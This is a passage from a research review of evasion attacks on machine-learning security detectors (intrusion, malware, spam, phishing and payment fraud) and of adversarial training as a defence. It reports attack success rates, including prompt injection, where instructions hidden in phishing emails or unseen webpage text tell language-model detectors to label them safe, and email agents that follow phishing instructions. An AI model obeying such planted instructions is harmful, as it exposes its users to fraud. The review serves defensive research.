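| Jin and Apostolaki | Packet sequence, with its meaning preserved | 35.31% (median) | 0.79 |
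| You and colleagues | Length, timing and flags of each packet | 92.78% (average) | 0.13 |
| NetMasquerade | The traffic itself, including extra packets | over 96.65% (average) | below 0.07 |
| *TANTRA* | Packet timing only | 99.99% (average) | about 0 |

Three of the four rates are higher than the 74.6% that PGD reached on unrepaired records, which suggests that altering real traffic does not always make an attack weaker, although the studies used different detectors and data. Comparisons within single studies suggest that it does. PANDA lost most of its effect once Bunzel and Siwakoti saved the traffic, and Ennaji and colleagues found that an attack on the features succeeded more often than their timing attack, though the feature attack had the advantage of querying the detector many times.

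A plausible reason for the high success rates is that the attacker, as with software, need not stay within a small feature-space budget. Adding one 1,500-byte packet to the four-packet connection raises its total from 1,680 bytes to 3,180 and its mean packet length from 420 to 636. Any sender can make this change, but a feature-space test with a small $\epsilon$ would exclude it. The NetMasquerade paper gives this as the reason that defences built around small changes to features struggle against its attack.

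Attacks that learn from the detector's answers rest on a strong assumption, because an outsider does not normally see those answers and would have to infer them, for instance from whether a connection goes through. Ennaji and colleagues add that operators increasingly limit and log repeated queries.

As with malware, the altered traffic must still do its harm, and *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticises earlier attacks on real traffic for not testing this. For example, a flood that sends 10,000 packets a second overwhelms its target through speed. If the attacker spaces the packets 50 milliseconds apart to imitate ordinary traffic, the rate drops to 20 a second, and the packets do little harm even if the detector lets them through. A slow password-guessing attack could use the same timing and still work.

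## How much do malware, phishing and fraud detectors lose?

To be useful to an attacker, disguised malware must still run, a disguised phishing email must still persuade its reader, and a disguised fraudulent payment must still deliver money or goods. Within these limits, recent attacks cut the F1 of Android malware detectors from about 0.86 to below 0.3. Language models that detect phishing lost little performance when researchers reworded emails once, but far more when the emails were optimised against a particular model. Results for payment fraud detectors range from almost no loss to almost total failure.

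### Programs that must still run

Most Android malware detectors are static, which means they examine an app without running it. An app is a compressed archive containing code and a manifest, which declares what the app needs from the phone, such as permission to send text messages. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. Software lists the app's permissions, the system functions it calls and the network addresses it contains, then records each possible feature as 1 if the app has it and 0 if not. The study used 10,000 such features from Drebin, the standard set.

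Attackers can easily change a feature from 0 to 1 by adding something that the program never uses. Changing a 1 to a 0 is much riskier because the program may need that feature. Spyware, for example, can't steal text messages if the attacker removes its permission to read them. Attackers therefore mostly have to add harmless features to outweigh the suspicious ones.

This is why Pierazzi and colleagues listed preserved semantics as a constraint on problem-space attacks. In Scano and colleagues' stricter test on a real phone, 46 of 50 apps altered with their own attack, DroidBreaker, still behaved as before. With AdvDroidZero, an earlier attack that copies blocks of code from harmless apps, only 28 of 50 did. Pierazzi and colleagues' attack produced no working apps until Scano and colleagues fixed two faults in its software. After that, 32 of 50 passed according to the results table, but 38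 according to the text.

### Android detectors before and after an attack

Scano and colleagues trained three detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019 and tested them on 6,250 apps from 2020 to 2022. They then altered 100 malicious apps that the detectors had caught, allowing the attacker 40 queries to the detector and no knowledge of its internals. They report evasion rates and clean scores but no F1 under attack, which a short calculation can supply. If a detector has recall $r$ and precision $p$, and the attack hides a share $s$ of the malware it used to catch, then

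$$F_1' = \frac{2r(1-s)}{1 + r(1-s) + r\,(1/p - 1)}.$$

The attack does not change the number of false alarms, which is the last term in the denominator. Before the attack, the Drebin detector had a recall of 0.773 and a precision of 0.977. Corrected for apps that no longer worked, DroidBreaker's evasion rate was 88%, so recall falls to 0.093 and F1 to 0.17.

| Detector | Clean F1 | F1 under AdvDroidZero | F1 under DroidBreaker |
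|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| SecSVM (designed to resist attacks) | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| APIGraph | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.28 |

These figures assume that the attacker disguises every malicious app and that the 100 test apps are typical. Even so, the choice of attack mattered far more than the choice of detector. A tester using only AdvDroidZero would have thought all three detectors fairly robust. AdvDroidZero was also much stronger on an older collection of apps, evading Drebin 84% of the time before the correction, compared with 31% here.

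Scano and colleagues also tested commercial products through VirusTotal, which runs about 70 antivirus scanners on each file. On average, only 27% of the scanners flagged the original apps, and 13% flagged the altered ones. As a control, the researchers replaced only each app's digital signature, which changes the file's fingerprint but not its code, and the share fell to 22%. About a third of the drop may therefore reflect scanners that look for exact copies of known files.

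McFadden and colleagues tested an attacker who saw only the detector's verdicts and could make at most 20 queries per app. Using reinforcement learning on a substitute detector, the attacker trained a program to choose which pieces of harmless code to add and when to try the result on the target. Across seven detectors and three sets of features, the program evaded detection 78.8% of the time, rising to 96.6% when the substitute had the same design as the target. A version that chose its additions at random still succeeded 59.4% of the time, so most of the evasion required no skill in choosing what to add.

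DRMD, one of the seven detectors, was much less robust against REPLICANT than against four other attacks. With a substitute of the same design as DRMD, three established attacks and the random attack evaded it between 14.5% and 34.0% of the time. REPLICANT evaded it 90.2% of the time, using the same stock of harmless code.

The 78.8% success rate may overstate the real danger. McFadden and colleagues worked from the known effect of each addition on the features, and argue that adding code leaves the malware's original behaviour intact. Scano and colleagues found that attacks of this type did not always do so. If only 32 of 50 altered apps worked, as in their test of the repaired attack, the success rate would be closer to 50%.

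McFadden and colleagues also tested only malware that every detector had caught beforehand, so their figure leaves out the threats that detectors miss anyway. They report that detectors misclassified 63.8% of malware from 2022 even without an attack. If that is the average for a single detector, recall was about 36% before the attack, which would reduce it to about 8%. Doubtful labels explain part of the high misclassification rate. It fell to 46.9% when the researchers counted an app as malware only if at least four VirusTotal scanners flagged it, instead of two.

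*DeepTrust* (2025) describes a benchmark in which detectors qualify only if they raise false alarms on at most 1% of harmless apps. The organisers then measure each detector's recall with 0, 25, 50 and 100 altered features, which shows both its recall before any attack and how quickly that recall falls as more features are altered.

### Windows programs and language models that read code

Static malware detectors for Windows examine program files in the Portable Executable format without running them. *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems* (2025) points out that some malware behaviour is hard to infer this way, and recommends adding known-malware signatures or an analysis of the running program.

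*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) presents 33,596 altered Windows files and scores them with EMBER, a widely used static classifier, and with antivirus products. Files with the highest original scores tended to lose the least, so they would be the hardest for an attacker to hide. A fall in score reduces recall only when it takes a file below the alarm threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, a file that drops from 0.99 to 0.90 still raises an alarm, but one that drops from 0.82 to 0.78 does not.

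Developers have also begun to use large language models to read code. *Digital Camouflage* (Böke and Torka, 2025) tested whether three general-purpose models could find security flaws in 40 short functions, half of which were safe, although the paper describes this as malware detection. The models received the code in a compiler's intermediate format, before and after obfuscation, which makes a program harder to analyse without changing what it does.

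| Model | F1 before → after | Recall before → after | Safe functions cleared, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.81 → 0.63 | 85% → 80% | 75% → 25% |
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 0.70 → 0.65 | 75% → 80% | 60% → 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.67 → 0.69 | 70% → 90% | 60% → 30% |

After obfuscation, recall rose for two of the three models, and the main change was a surge in false alarms, perhaps because the models flagged any code that looked unusual. These results suggest the opposite of Böke and Torka's conclusion that obfuscation makes the models label flawed functions as safe. A program that called every function flawed would score an F1 of 0.67 on this test, about the same as the models after obfuscation. With 20 functions in each group, one answer moves recall by five points, so the differences between models mean little. The study is weak evidence about malware, but it suggests that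 disguised code may cause an operator more problems through false alarms than through misses.

### Fixed changes to spam

The simplest spam and phishing filters count the words in a message and give each a weight, while newer ones use language models that take context into account. A sender can change the spelling, wording and layout as long as the reader still understands the message and responds to it.

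In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to recognise spam text messages. On 558 test messages, it caught 66 of 71 spam messages and raised two false alarms, for an F1 of 94.96%. They then applied the same prepared changes to each of a few spam messages, swapping characters, adding spaces and appending a harmless closing phrase. No message flipped from spam to legitimate, and for most, the estimated probability of spam barely changed.

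The filter missed one message in its original form but caught the version with swapped characters. When the researchers added a cleaning step that undid such changes, the filter missed the message again.

This result is weak evidence of how the filter would cope with a determined spammer. The test covered only a handful of messages, and Hummel and colleagues did not compute an F1 score for altered ones. Even if the changes could make the filter miss half the spam it normally catches, it would still catch four altered messages in a row about 6% of the time.

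More importantly, the researchers chose the changes in advance. A fixed change $\delta_0$ tests one point in the set $S$ of changes open to the attacker, whereas an optimised attack searches the set for the lowest score:

$$\min_{\delta \in S} \; g(x + \delta) \;\leq\; g(x + \delta_0).$$

A fixed test can reveal a weak filter, but a filter that passes may still be easy to evade because attackers can try edits the test didn't include. Suppose a spammer has 20 possible edits, each with a 5% chance of getting a given message through. A test of one edit would measure a 5% evasion rate. If the edits succeed independently, a spammer who can try all 20 has a 64% chance ($1 - 0.95^{20}$) of getting the message through. The gap is usually smaller in practice because real edits overlap in their effects, but a spammer can also combine edits, which widens it again.

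In the same paper's experiment on handwritten digits, PGD cut accuracy from 98.63% to 0.41% at the largest budget. Hummel and colleagues conclude that vulnerability depends strongly on the type of data. Their comparison cannot establish this, because they used the model's gradients to attack the images but only prepared edits to attack the text. They acknowledge that their text experiment involved no search and does not show such filters to be robust in general.

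Other text filters have done much worse. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) cites a study in which altered spam got past machine learning filters more than 90% of the time. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) criticises the research on text messages for focusing on changed characters. A filter that withstands misspellings may still fail when the sender rewrites the sentence.

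### Language models as phishing detectors

Phishing detectors are often almost perfectly accurate on emails that haven't been altered to evade them. *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (2026) cites accuracies of 99.39% for a classifier based on word frequencies and 99.61% for one based on the language model BERT, but notes that researchers have rarely tested both kinds against the same attack. *Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era* (2025) compared them on emails reworded by a language model and found that both kinds lost accuracy, but traditional models lost more. This is probably because rewording replaces the words that a word-counting model relies on but leaves the email's request intact.

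In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) tested whether rewording helps phishing emails evade three general-purpose models, all since superseded. They took emails that all three had caught and asked GPT-4o to rewrite them in polished business language with the same meaning. Of the 189 usable rewrites, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 24 (12.7%), GPT-4o missed eight (4.2%) and Grok-3 missed none.

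To see what this does to F1, take the researchers' test with 20 phishing emails among 200. Claude caught all 20 with a precision of 0.684, for an F1 of 0.81. If rewording hid 12.7% of them, F1 would fall to about 0.75. The choice of instructions made a bigger difference than that. Grok-3's F1 was 0.46 when the prompt listed the warning signs to look for and 0.69 when it simply asked for a verdict. (Some of these scores need caution. With 20 phishing emails, recall can only be a multiple of 5%, yet the paper lists values such as 87.5% and 97.5%.)

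The rewording rates are probably lower than a determined attacker would achieve. Each email was rewritten only once, without tuning against the model, and the researchers had selected emails that all three models classified easily.

Unlike word-counting filters, language models also follow instructions in text, so an attacker can hide an instruction in the email itself, which researchers call prompt injection. When Hasan and colleagues added six kinds of instructions to the reworded emails, each telling the model to classify the email as safe, between 1.1% and 2.9% of the emails got through. In a second test, they added one kind of instruction to 1,000 original phishing emails, and Grok-3 let 12.3% of them through. Grok-3 may have missed some of those even without the instruction, since its overall accuracy without any attack was only 88%, and the paper does not separate out those emails.

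Websites give an attacker more places to hide such instructions. A detector may read a page's address, its code and an image of the page, and the code can contain text that visitors never see. *Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026) tested attacks that exploit this difference between what detectors read and what visitors see, and found that even the best models remained vulnerable, both in controlled tests and on real phishing sites.

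*AgentPhishing* (2026) gives the clearest measurement of what optimisation adds. It tested six email agents, programs that use a language model to read a person's email and act on it. All six caught every phishing email from public collections and carried out none of the requests in them. The study then generated new phishing emails and optimised them against each agent. It combined missed detections, obedience to the email and F1 into a susceptibility score, on which higher is worse. Optimising the new emails raised the score from 0.12 to 0.95 for the agent built on the model Qwen, and also raised it substantially for the agents built on Kimi, Grok and GPT.

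When the agents missed a phishing email, those built on Qwen and Kimi often followed its instructions. Those built on Grok and GPT often failed to recognise the phishing but followed the instructions less. An F1 score for detection would count both outcomes equally, although only following the instructions leads directly to harm.

Models may have seen the public email collections, or discussions of them, during training, so a perfect score on them may reflect familiarity as well as skill. The six agents' scores differed widely on the optimised test, although they were indistinguishable on the fixed one.

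### What a fraudster can set

A payment fraud detector reads a row of data about each transaction. Some entries describe the payment itself, such as the amount, the card brand and the merchant's country. Others summarise history, such as how much the customer usually spends or how many frauds a payment terminal has seen. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, divide the row from the fraudster's point of view:

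$$x = \langle x_c, x_k, x_u \rangle.$$

The fraudster controls $x_c$ (for example, the amount), knows but cannot change $x_k$ (details of the stolen card), and does not know $x_u$ (usually the history). The fraudster aims to choose $x_c$ so that the detector accepts the payment whatever $x_u$ is.

Lunghi and colleagues point out that fraudsters' changes to a payment do not have to be small. People review only the few payments that the software rates as most suspicious, so a strange-looking payment can go through unreviewed if the software accepts it. But unlike attackers who alter images, fraudsters can test the software only by attempting real fraud, and they may lose the card if an attempt fails.

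The researchers trained a random forest and a neural network on simulated payments, half of them fraudulent. Both models had an F1 score of 0.88 and missed just under a fifth of ordinary frauds. An attack program then learned from the detector's decisions over 4,000 attempted frauds. The table shows the share that succeeded.

| What the fraudster lacks | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
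| Nothing (sets every entry) | 75% | 89% |
| Customer history | 74% | 92% |
| Terminal history | 53% | 91% |
| Both histories | 28% | 97% |

The last row is the most realistic, and in it the forest lost very little. On the same assumptions as for malware, its F1 would fall from 0.88 to about 0.82, while the neural network's would fall from 0.88 to 0.06. This ranking does not carry over to other systems, though, since the forest was the model whose performance collapsed in the network tests by Raj and colleagues.

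The attack on the neural network worked better when the fraudster controlled less, probably because the program had fewer entries to learn about and so found a good combination sooner. When it could choose only the payment's own details, it succeeded in 80% of its first 300 attempts.

Real fraudsters would learn more slowly than those modelled by Lunghi and colleagues, who assume a clear verdict after every payment. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) explains that investigators may review a payment later and block the card, so an accepted payment does not prove that the fraudster's method is safe. Automatic checks also limit how often anyone can use one card.

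### Small changes to real payment records

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tests the same attack under different rules about what the attacker may change. It measures performance by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing scores roughly the base rate, which is 0.035 for the online payments in the table and 0.20 for the loans. The attacker has full knowledge of the target model, a neural network, and a budget of 0.1.

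| Data | Clean | Any change | Records repaired at each step | Repaired, and only entries the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments (IEEE-CIS) | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.079 | 0.412 |
| Simulated card payments (Sparkov) | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.440 | 0.501 |
| Loans (LCLD) | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

Without rules, the attack produces impossible records, such as a card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard. The repair step restores a single card type. For loans, it recalculates the monthly instalment from the amount, interest rate and term. A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of 332. If the attack lowers the amount to 9,000, the repair step has to lower the instalment to 299, or the lender's software could reject the record as inconsistent.

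El-Mahmoud and colleagues repaired network records only after the attack had finished, and left for future work an attack that follows the rules for valid records throughout. Building those rules into the attack can produce far more successful records, as the loan results show. When Zeng and colleagues ran the unrestricted attack and discarded invalid records afterwards, an average of 3.7 successful records remained. When they built the rules into the attack and let it change only what a borrower controls, there were 2,832.

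Limiting the attacker to realistic entries almost eliminated the damage on the online payments but made no difference on the loans. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to where the useful information lies. A borrower fills in the loan amount, income and purpose, and the model relies on them. In the online payment data, the model relies mostly on entries that the payment company generates internally, which a fraudster cannot edit. (The loan model predicts default rather than fraud, and it was poor even before the attack.)

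The score of 0.412 is reassuring only about attacks that make small changes. The attacker could change each numerical entry by at most a tenth of its standard deviation, which would be 20 dollars if payment amounts had a standard deviation of 200 dollars. Real fraudsters switch cards or change the timing of their attempts, according to *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026), and Lunghi and colleagues let their attacker choose any value that was not extreme. Zeng and colleagues also applied the limits on entries only to neural networks and a mixed group of models, not to tree-based models alone, although they describe tree-based models as the common choice in practice.

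Fraud detectors' scores in the absence of an attack also need careful interpretation. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) tested a detector under a strict limit on false alarms, with frauds making up about 3% of payments. With no attacker, it caught 1,141 frauds and missed 2,923, a recall of 28% and an F1 of 0.42. Even a perfect attack could hide only 28 more frauds in every 100, because the detector already misses the other 72. The F1 of 0.88 in the tests by Lunghi and colleagues came from data in which half the payments were fraudulent.

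### The results side by side

The F1 scores under attack for Scano and colleagues and for Lunghi and colleagues are calculated from their published rates. Scores in different rows are not directly comparable because the measures and attackers differ.

| Study | Dataset and detector | What the attacker knows | Metric | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scano and colleagues | Android apps, 2020–2022; Drebin | Answers to 40 queries | F1 | 0.86 | 0.17 |
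| McFadden and colleagues | Android malware that every detector caught; seven detectors | Verdicts from 20 queries, plus a substitute model | Recall | 100% | 21% |
| Böke and Torka | 40 C functions; ChatGPT-4o | Nothing (fixed changes) | F1 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Hummel and colleagues | SMS spam; DistilBERT | Nothing (fixed changes) | F1 | 0.95 | Not measured; no flips in a few examples |
| Hasan and colleagues | 189 phishing emails; Claude Sonnet 4 | Nothing (one rewording) | Recall | 99.5% | 87.3% |
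| *AgentPhishing* | Generated phishing emails; agent built on Qwen | Optimised against the agent | Susceptibility (higher is worse) | 0.12 (not optimised) | 0.95 |
| Lunghi and colleagues | Simulated payments; random forest | Verdicts, but no customer or terminal history | F1 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Lunghi and colleagues | Simulated payments; neural network | Verdicts, but no customer or terminal history | F1 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
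| Zeng and colleagues | IEEE-CIS payments; neural network | Everything; can change any entry | PR-AUC | 0.433 | 0.075 |
| Zeng and colleagues | IEEE-CIS payments; neural network | Everything; can change only realistic entries | PR-AUC | 0.433 | 0.412 |

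## Does training on attacks restore the score?

Adversarial training restores some, and sometimes most, of the lost score, but mainly against attacks like those used in training. In the strongest recent study of Android malware detectors, it cut an attack's success rate from 99.9% to 9.9%. When attackers could make changes that the training had not covered, their success rate rose to 91.3%. The evidence for network intrusion detectors is weaker, and one of the best-looking results comes from a test that provides little evidence about real attacks.

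### One training step

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ to make its average loss small. Adversarial training makes the average loss small after an attacker has done as much damage as the budget allows:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

The inner maximum is the evasion attack, and the outer minimum is the training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network, so developers approximate it with an attack such as PGD. One training step then goes as follows:

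1. Take a small batch of labelled examples.
2. Attack each example, using the gradients of the current model.
3. Give each altered copy the label of its original, and compute the loss on both.
4. Adjust the parameters slightly to reduce that loss.

The developer repeats this for every batch. The attacks need recomputing each time, because each adjustment changes the model.

The toy detector from the first section had the score $3x_1 - 2x_2 - 0.5$, and an attacker with a budget of 0.15 moved a threat from $(0.60, 0.40)$ to $(0.45, 0.55)$, where the detector raises no alarm. If the developer takes one training step on that altered threat alone, with a step size of 0.5, the score becomes roughly $3.13x_1 - 1.85x_2 - 0.22$.

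| Item | Features | Score before the step | Score after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat, unaltered | (0.60, 0.40) | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Threat, altered within a budget of 0.15 | (0.45, 0.55) | −0.25 | 0.17 |
| Threat, altered within a budget of 0.20 | (0.40, 0.60) | −0.50 | −0.08 |
| Harmless item | (0.30, 0.30) | −0.20 | 0.17 |

After training on attacks, the detector flags the altered threat, but it also flags a harmless item that used to pass, and an attacker with a slightly larger budget still evades it. A real training batch also includes harmless items, and training on them lowers their scores again, so the result is a compromise between catching altered threats and letting harmless items pass.

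### What the training costs

Adversarial training is slower than ordinary training because it generates attacks as it goes. Each step of PGD adds a pass through the model, so ten steps raise the number of passes per update from one to about eleven. Training time can rise by less than that, probably because much of a small model's training time goes to other work. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (Nasir, Javed and colleagues, 2026), a pass through the data took 1.2 minutes with ordinary training and 2.8 minutes with adversarial training. Training time also depends on the attack used. *RoMA* (2025), a method for tracing malware to its source from raw bytes, took less than half the training time of a PGD-based rival.

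Training on attacks can also lower the score when nobody attacks, as the false alarm in the toy example suggests. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, measured this on a model that identifies the file type of Gmail attachments so that each one goes to the right malware scanner. The ordinary model was 99% accurate. A version trained to withstand 10 altered bytes was 97% accurate, and one trained to withstand 15 was less than 90% accurate. Across a million files, the drop from 99% to 97% means 20,000 more wrong labels.

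This protection can be narrow. In the same experiment, the attack succeeded almost every time once the attacker altered more bytes than the training had allowed for, and real attackers have little reason to stay within that limit. The test was also not adaptive, because the attacks came from a public copy of the model. Nasr and colleagues warn that a determined attacker could build a better substitute by repeating the adversarial training, and they did not pursue the defence further. Protection was also narrow for the X-ray detector, which was trained on PGD images but stayed vulnerable to X-Adv, a different kind of attack.

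### Training examples that could exist

The formula above lets the attacker change any feature within the budget, even when no working malware could have the resulting features, and training on such changes can cause false alarms. For example, if PGD removes spyware's permission to read text messages, the altered record resembles many harmless apps but no working spyware. A detector trained to call that record malware may start flagging those apps as well.

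A better inner problem searches over working programs. In the notation of Pierazzi and colleagues, it is

$$\max_{T \in \mathcal{T}} \; L\big(\theta, \varphi(T(z)), y\big),$$

where $z$ is the original program, $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of transformations that keep it working, and $\varphi$ computes its features. This search is slower, because gradients with respect to the features do not say which transformation to apply. Cortellazzi, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *How to train your antivirus*, worked on a model from a commercial antivirus company and concluded that adversarial training could not be applied there in its standard form. Lucas, Pai and colleagues, in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, had studied it for detectors that read a program's raw bytes.

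Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, compared the two kinds of training example on Android malware. The realistic examples come from Pierazzi and colleagues' attack. The table gives F1 scores on unaltered apps, as percentages.

| Detector | Features | Ordinary training | Trained on PGD | Trained on realistic examples |
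|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Drebin | 88.9 | 89.7 | 89.1 |
| Linear model | Drebin | 86.1 | 72.6 | 85.1 |
| Decision tree | Drebin | 81.4 | 79.4 | 82.1 |
| Linear model | RAMDA (a smaller set) | 71.3 | 51.8 | 70.9 |

PGD training lowered the linear models' clean performance by 13.5 and 19.5 points, while training on realistic examples lowered it by 1 point or less. The neural network lost nothing with either method, presumably because it can bend its boundary around the impossible records, while a linear model has to move the whole boundary. The loss of clean performance therefore depends on both the model and the training examples.

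Training on realistic examples does not guarantee protection against other attacks, however. On the Drebin features, a neural network trained on the attack of Pierazzi and colleagues gained 63.6% robustness against that attack but only 0.3% against EvadeDroid, another realistic attack that learns from the detector's responses. Training on JSMA, an attack that ignores the constraints, gained 59.3% against the Pierazzi attack and 48.4% against EvadeDroid. According to Bostani and colleagues, such differences arise because training helps when it alters the same features that the later attack will use. On the smaller RAMDA feature set, training a network on EvadeDroid protected it well against both realistic attacks.

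A developer who trains on examples that obey the constraints protects the clean score, but if those examples come from a single realistic attack, they may cover only a small part of what an attacker can do.

### Regularising an intrusion detector layer by layer

Regularisation adds terms to the loss that penalise unwanted properties of a model. Nasir and colleagues added several to adversarial training for a network intrusion detector, in a method they call LARAR. The most distinctive one uses a vulnerability score for each layer of the network:

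$$\text{LVS}^{(l)} = \text{average of } \frac{\|h^{(l)}(x') - h^{(l)}(x)\|_2}{\|h^{(l)}(x)\|_2},$$

where $h^{(l)}(x)$ is the output of layer $l$ for the original input and $h^{(l)}(x')$ is its output for the altered one. A score of 0.15 means that the attack shifts the layer's output by 15% of its size. The loss includes the sum of these scores, each multiplied by a weight $w^{(l)}$ that the network learns during training. Further terms keep the last layer's output and the gradients similar on clean and altered inputs.

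The researchers trained on 65,865 flows from UNSW-NB15, a public traffic dataset, and tested on another 16,467. During training, they gradually raised the budget from 0 to 0.3. The recovery fractions below are calculated from their F1 scores.

| Training | Clean F1 | F1 under FGSM | F1 under PGD | Recovery (FGSM, PGD) | Minutes per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.950 | 0.119 | 0.084 | – | 1.2 |
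| Adversarial | 0.950 | 0.265 | 0.277 | 17%, 22% | 2.8 |
| Adversarial, with LARAR | 0.950 | 0.313 | 0.327 | 23%, 28% | 3.3 |

The defence did not reduce performance on clean flows. But the defended detector correctly classified only 33% of the flows altered by PGD, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing at random between "normal" and "attack". Most of the recovery came from ordinary adversarial training, and the extra terms added about six percentage points.

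The learned weights cannot have worked as intended. Nasir and colleagues wanted them to grow on vulnerable layers, but training reduces the total loss, and the easiest way to reduce a penalty is to lower its weight. Both weights started at 1 and ended near −19. Once a weight is negative, the loss falls when the layer becomes less stable.

The size of the final weights supports this reading. The optimiser moves a parameter by about 0.001 per update when its gradient keeps the same sign, and 20 passes over the data in batches of 64 make about 20,600 updates. A steady decrease from 1 would therefore end near −19.6, close to the reported values of −19.3 and −19.1, so these values mostly reflect how long training lasted. The vulnerability scores did fall, from about 0.16 and 0.17 to 0.12 and 0.11, but the other terms in the loss probably caused the drop. Holding the weights constant, or forcing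 them to stay positive with a constant sum, would be a simple repair.

The PGD attack was also weaker than its budget of 0.3 allowed, because it took ten steps of 0.01 from a random starting point and so could move each feature by at most 0.1 from that point. Against a linear model, such an attack would produce less than a third of the shift that FGSM produces in one step. That would explain why PGD did less damage than FGSM to both defended networks, when it should do at least as much. Training used the same short attack, so it rarely included the worst-case inputs the networks were supposed to learn from.

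The attacker in these tests had full access to the model but used standard attacks, and Nasir and colleagues leave adaptive ones to future work. The attacks also changed flow records directly, with no check that real traffic could produce the altered records. Until someone reruns the test with a longer PGD attack, 28% is best treated as an upper estimate for this defence.

### When one generator writes both the lessons and the exam

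Developers can also train on examples from a generative network. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator produces artificial records while a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. Basuki and Kurniasih used a version that concentrates on records that are hard for the discriminator to classify. They trained one generator for each of the three rarest attack classes in a public traffic dataset. The generated records brought each class up to about 6,000 training examples, including infiltration, which had started with 29.

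On real traffic, the macro-F1 of the main detector, a transformer adapted to tables of numbers, rose from 82.96% to 86.50%. Web attacks accounted for the whole gain. Their F1 rose from 0.29 to 0.61, adding 4.0 points to the eight-class average. Botnet traffic added 0.9 points and infiltration subtracted 1.3. After the gain, more than half of the alarms for web attacks were still wrong.

Other models hardly benefited from the artificial data. A random forest scored 96.08% without it and 96.14% with it, far above the transformer in both cases. The forest's training gave extra weight to rare classes and the transformer's did not, so reweighting the classes might have given the transformer some of the same improvement.

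In the robustness test, Basuki and Kurniasih replaced the real test samples of the three classes with samples from the generators. Every detector trained without artificial data had a performance drop rate of 100%. The transformer trained with it had drop rates of −24.75% for botnets, −3.80% for web attacks and −9.80% for infiltration, which means it did better on the generated attacks than on real ones.

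The transformer trained on the generator's output recognised all of the generator's samples, while the detectors trained without artificial data recognised none. On real infiltration samples, the transformer caught six of seven and raised three false alarms, for an F1 of 12/16, or 0.75. Its published drop rate of −9.80% on the generated samples means that F1 rose to 14/17, or 0.824, because it caught all seven with the same three false alarms. The same calculation gives perfect recall for the other two classes.

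This shows that a detector can learn to recognise the output of a particular generator, but not that it resists an attacker who uses anything else. When the researchers used slightly noisy copies of real infiltration samples instead of the generator's output, the transformer's F1 on real infiltration traffic was still 0.75, but its drop rate on generated samples went back to 100%.

It is also unclear whether the undefended detectors failed, because nobody checked that the generated records described working attacks. The infiltration generator had so few examples that its output barely resembled infiltration traffic by the researchers' own measure, so a detector that does not label such a record "infiltration" may be right. The generator also targeted the boundary between real and artificial records, which need not be near the detector's boundary between harmless and malicious traffic.

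The recovery fraction is 141% for botnets, 216% for web attacks and 96% for infiltration. A fraction above 100% means the defence restored more than the attack removed, which usually points to a problem with the test. No attack in the study was adaptive, since none searched for inputs that the defended detector would miss.

Training on the artificial data also made a decision tree raise more false alarms. When the researchers added slight random noise to harmless traffic, the tree wrongly flagged 10% to 12% of it if trained without the data and 37% to 49% if trained with it. The transformer's false alarm rate stayed below 3%.

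### Malware detectors that face a new attack each round

Retraining a detector on one round of attacks prepares it for the old model's weaknesses, but an attacker will look for weaknesses in the retrained model. Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, measured how much this matters on three families of Windows malware. They trained a random forest for each family and attacked it with an existing tool that alters programs automatically. One defence retrained the forest after a single round of attacks. The other repeated the cycle, attacking each new forest and adding the results to the training data, until the tool found nothing new.

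| Malware family | Evasion, undefended | Evasion after one round | Evasion after repeated rounds | F1 recovery (one round, repeated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.8% | 6.3% | 0% | 90%, 100% |
| Strab | 77.4% | 45.3% | 1.9% | 38%, 125% |
| DCRat | 96.0% | 90.0% | 0% | 8%, 106% |

(The recovery fractions are calculated from precision and recall on a mixture of original and altered files. Two exceed 100% because the final detectors also did better than the originals on unaltered files.)

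For DCRat, one round of training was almost useless. The tool found 155 new evasive files in each of three rounds and then found none. A developer who stopped after the first or second round would have seen no sign that success was close. For Strab, the one file that still got through took 3,118 queries, compared with an average of 31 before the defence.

The researchers reran the attack against each finished detector, which is a fairer test than reusing old adversarial examples. But the same tool generated the adversarial files for both training and testing, so an attacker with different methods might do better. Judging by the percentages, each family had only about 50 malicious test files, so a result of zero evasions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Each detector also had to recognise only one family. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* supports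 the general finding on two larger Windows datasets, where adding correctly labelled adversarial files to the training data lowered evasion rates.

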